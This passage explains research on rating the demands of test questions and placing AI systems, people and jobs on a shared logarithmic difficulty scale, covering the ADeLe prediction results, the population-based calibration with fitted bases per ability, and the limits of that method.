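Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. They ran 15 language models on the collection, and for each one trained a small statistical program that used only a question's ratings on the 18 scales and how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this program with one that used a standard numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model trained on the full text of the questions.

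Each figure in the table is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
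| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the full text on familiar tasks, but they predicted it better on unfamiliar ones, where prediction is most useful. They also gave more realistic probabilities, with predicted success rates on new benchmarks wrong by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the full text.

A score of 0.75 still means the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The score for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, was 0.71. So the ratings are better for estimating how often a model will succeed at a new kind of work than for deciding whether to trust it with one question. Zhou and colleagues think the predictions were weak partly because the study had too few very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Today's models are much stronger than o1, which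 makes the problem worse. The proposed remedy is a further guide that would divide everything now rated "5+" into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond.

### What share of the world could do it?

Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to mean the same thing on every scale. Their rule of thumb was that each step up should cut the share of people who can answer a question to about a tenth of what it was at the level below. They based this partly on statistics on how many people complete each stage of education, but they didn't check it against people's answers.

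Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check it. Several of them had worked on ADeLe. They define a question's level by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale, the factor by which the share of people who can answer a question shrinks at each level. If B is 10, a question that 10 percent of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1 percent can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1 percent can answer is at level 3. If B is 5, the 1 percent question is at level 2.9. A logarithmic scale can separate one person in a thousand from one in a million, whereas a profile of percentiles like DeepMind's puts both at the 99th percentile or just above it.

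Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues used five sets of questions with published human results and left out any that needed a picture.

| Source | Who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 | 300 |
| ICAR | Large international samples, mostly young | 25 |
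| UK Biobank | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 British and American residents | 401 |

They then asked language models to estimate how people across the whole world would do. For example, a PISA question gives a formula that connects the length of a man's steps with the number he takes per minute, and asks how fast Bernard walks if his steps are 0.80 metres long. Only 19 percent of the pupils got it right. They gave the models the question, that percentage and a description of the pupils, and asked for the chance that a random person anywhere in the world would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, health and how much people forget after they leave school. They used five models and 27 wordings of each prompt.

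### How far off the estimates are

To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models results from part of a sample, such as one country or one age group, and had them estimate the whole sample's results, which were already known. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| | ICAR | PISA | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in percentage points | 3–4 | 9–11 | 12–16 |
| Correlation with the true results | 0.92–0.98 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.53–0.71 |

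The models did well on ICAR. Assuming that the whole sample would do as well as the part gives an average error of about 7 points, and the models cut this by roughly 40 to 55 percent. They were hardly worth using on TIMSS, where making no adjustment gives an error of 13 points and a correlation of 0.83. Every model ordered the questions less accurately than the unadjusted numbers did.

The TIMSS errors also followed a pattern. The correlation was 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because it means the method fails predictably as a country's culture gets further from the one that dominates the models' training text. But a scale for the world population needs good estimates for those culturally distant countries,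 since most people don't live in places like England or Australia.

The final step, from a sample to the whole world, can't be checked against a known answer, and estimates varied a good deal between language models. For ICAR, one model's estimates for the world differed from the sample's results by 17 percentage points on average, and another's by 34.

Small errors in estimating how many people can answer a question can matter on a logarithmic scale. If 50 percent of people can answer it and the model estimates 53 percent, the level falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the true share is 1 percent and the model estimates 4 percent, the same three-point error lowers the level from 2 to 1.4. The scale is therefore least reliable for the hardest questions, which matter most for comparing advanced AI with people.

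### Knowledge compared with other abilities

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to work out a separate base for most of the abilities. The rule of thumb had been to use a base of 10 for all of them.

| Ability or demand | Fitted base |
|---|---|
| Length of the task | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
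| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

Each additional level of knowledge cuts the share of people who succeed to about a fifth, while each additional level of quantitative and logical reasoning cuts it by less than half. Based on the fitted lines, about 50 times as many people would succeed on a level-4 reasoning question as on a level-4 knowledge question. An AI system at level 4 on both would look balanced in ADeLe's original profile, although its knowledge would be far rarer among people than its reasoning.

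Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI does stand higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities. This is plausible, since these systems have read more than any person could. However, the paper doesn't include recalibrated profiles of any AI systems, so readers can't see how large the difference is or which models it applies to. The bases are also rough. Each comes from a line fitted to at most five points, and the line for understanding other minds wrongly implies that people find harder questions easier. There were too few hard questions of that kind to fit a line properly.

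### A job, a person and a population on one scale

If the estimates were good, such a scale could assign levels to both people and jobs, which neither ranks nor job tests can do alone. Suppose the adults in the dispatcher example are the only people in the world, the test covers the only ability the jobs require, and anyone who reaches a score can do tasks of that difficulty. Then, with a base of 10, everything in the example has a level.

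| | Test score | Share who reach it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels | 15 | 84% | 0.08 |
| Chloe | 17 | 73% | 0.14 |
| The median adult | 20 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Ben | 22 | 34% | 0.46 |
| Dispatching ambulances | 24 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Ana | 29 | 3.6% | 1.44 |
| The top 1 percent | 31.6 | 1% | 2.00 |

The job's minimum, the applicants' levels and the spread of the population are now measured in the same unit. The table shows both that Ben is above the median and that he is 0.21 below the minimum for dispatching. The levels should stay the same if another employer used a different test, even though the scores would change. An AI system could go in the same table.

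The scale has to stay fixed, though. Suppose again that better schooling lets every adult answer four more items. If the researchers recalculated the levels, dispatching would drop from 0.67 to 0.30 because half of all adults could now do it, even though the work was as demanding as before. If they kept the old scale, dispatching would stay at 0.67 and Ben would rise from 0.46 to 0.94, correctly showing that he can now do the job. Romero and colleagues compare their method to basing a unit of length on the average human foot. People can use the unit to measure feet without circular reasoning, and they don't have to redefine it when feet get bigger.

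### Judgements that remain

The scale doesn't determine what a job's minimum should be. A person's level is the difficulty at which she succeeds half the time, so a dispatcher whose level exactly matched the work would get about half the calls wrong. The station would want someone above that level, and how far above depends on how serious a mistake would be. Somebody also has to decide which of the 18 demands matter for dispatching and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The list doesn't include patience or a clear voice, which dispatchers also need.

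The choice of population is also a judgement, even when the choice is the whole world. The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues point out that AI can match this group more easily than it can match healthy, educated adults. The most populous countries also dominate any world average. A fixed scale would at least let readers look up where other groups fall on it.

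A harder problem is that the levels measure difficulty for people. A task that nearly everyone can do has a level close to 0, however hard it is for a machine. Ackerman noted that reading handwritten addresses was once an example. Romero and colleagues answer that, given a good measure of difficulty, people and AI systems tend to fail at the same questions, including in simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. ADeLe's success at predicting language models' results supports this, at least for written questions with definite answers. It is much weaker evidence about work such as calming a frightened caller, which many people can do without training and which no question in the collection tests.
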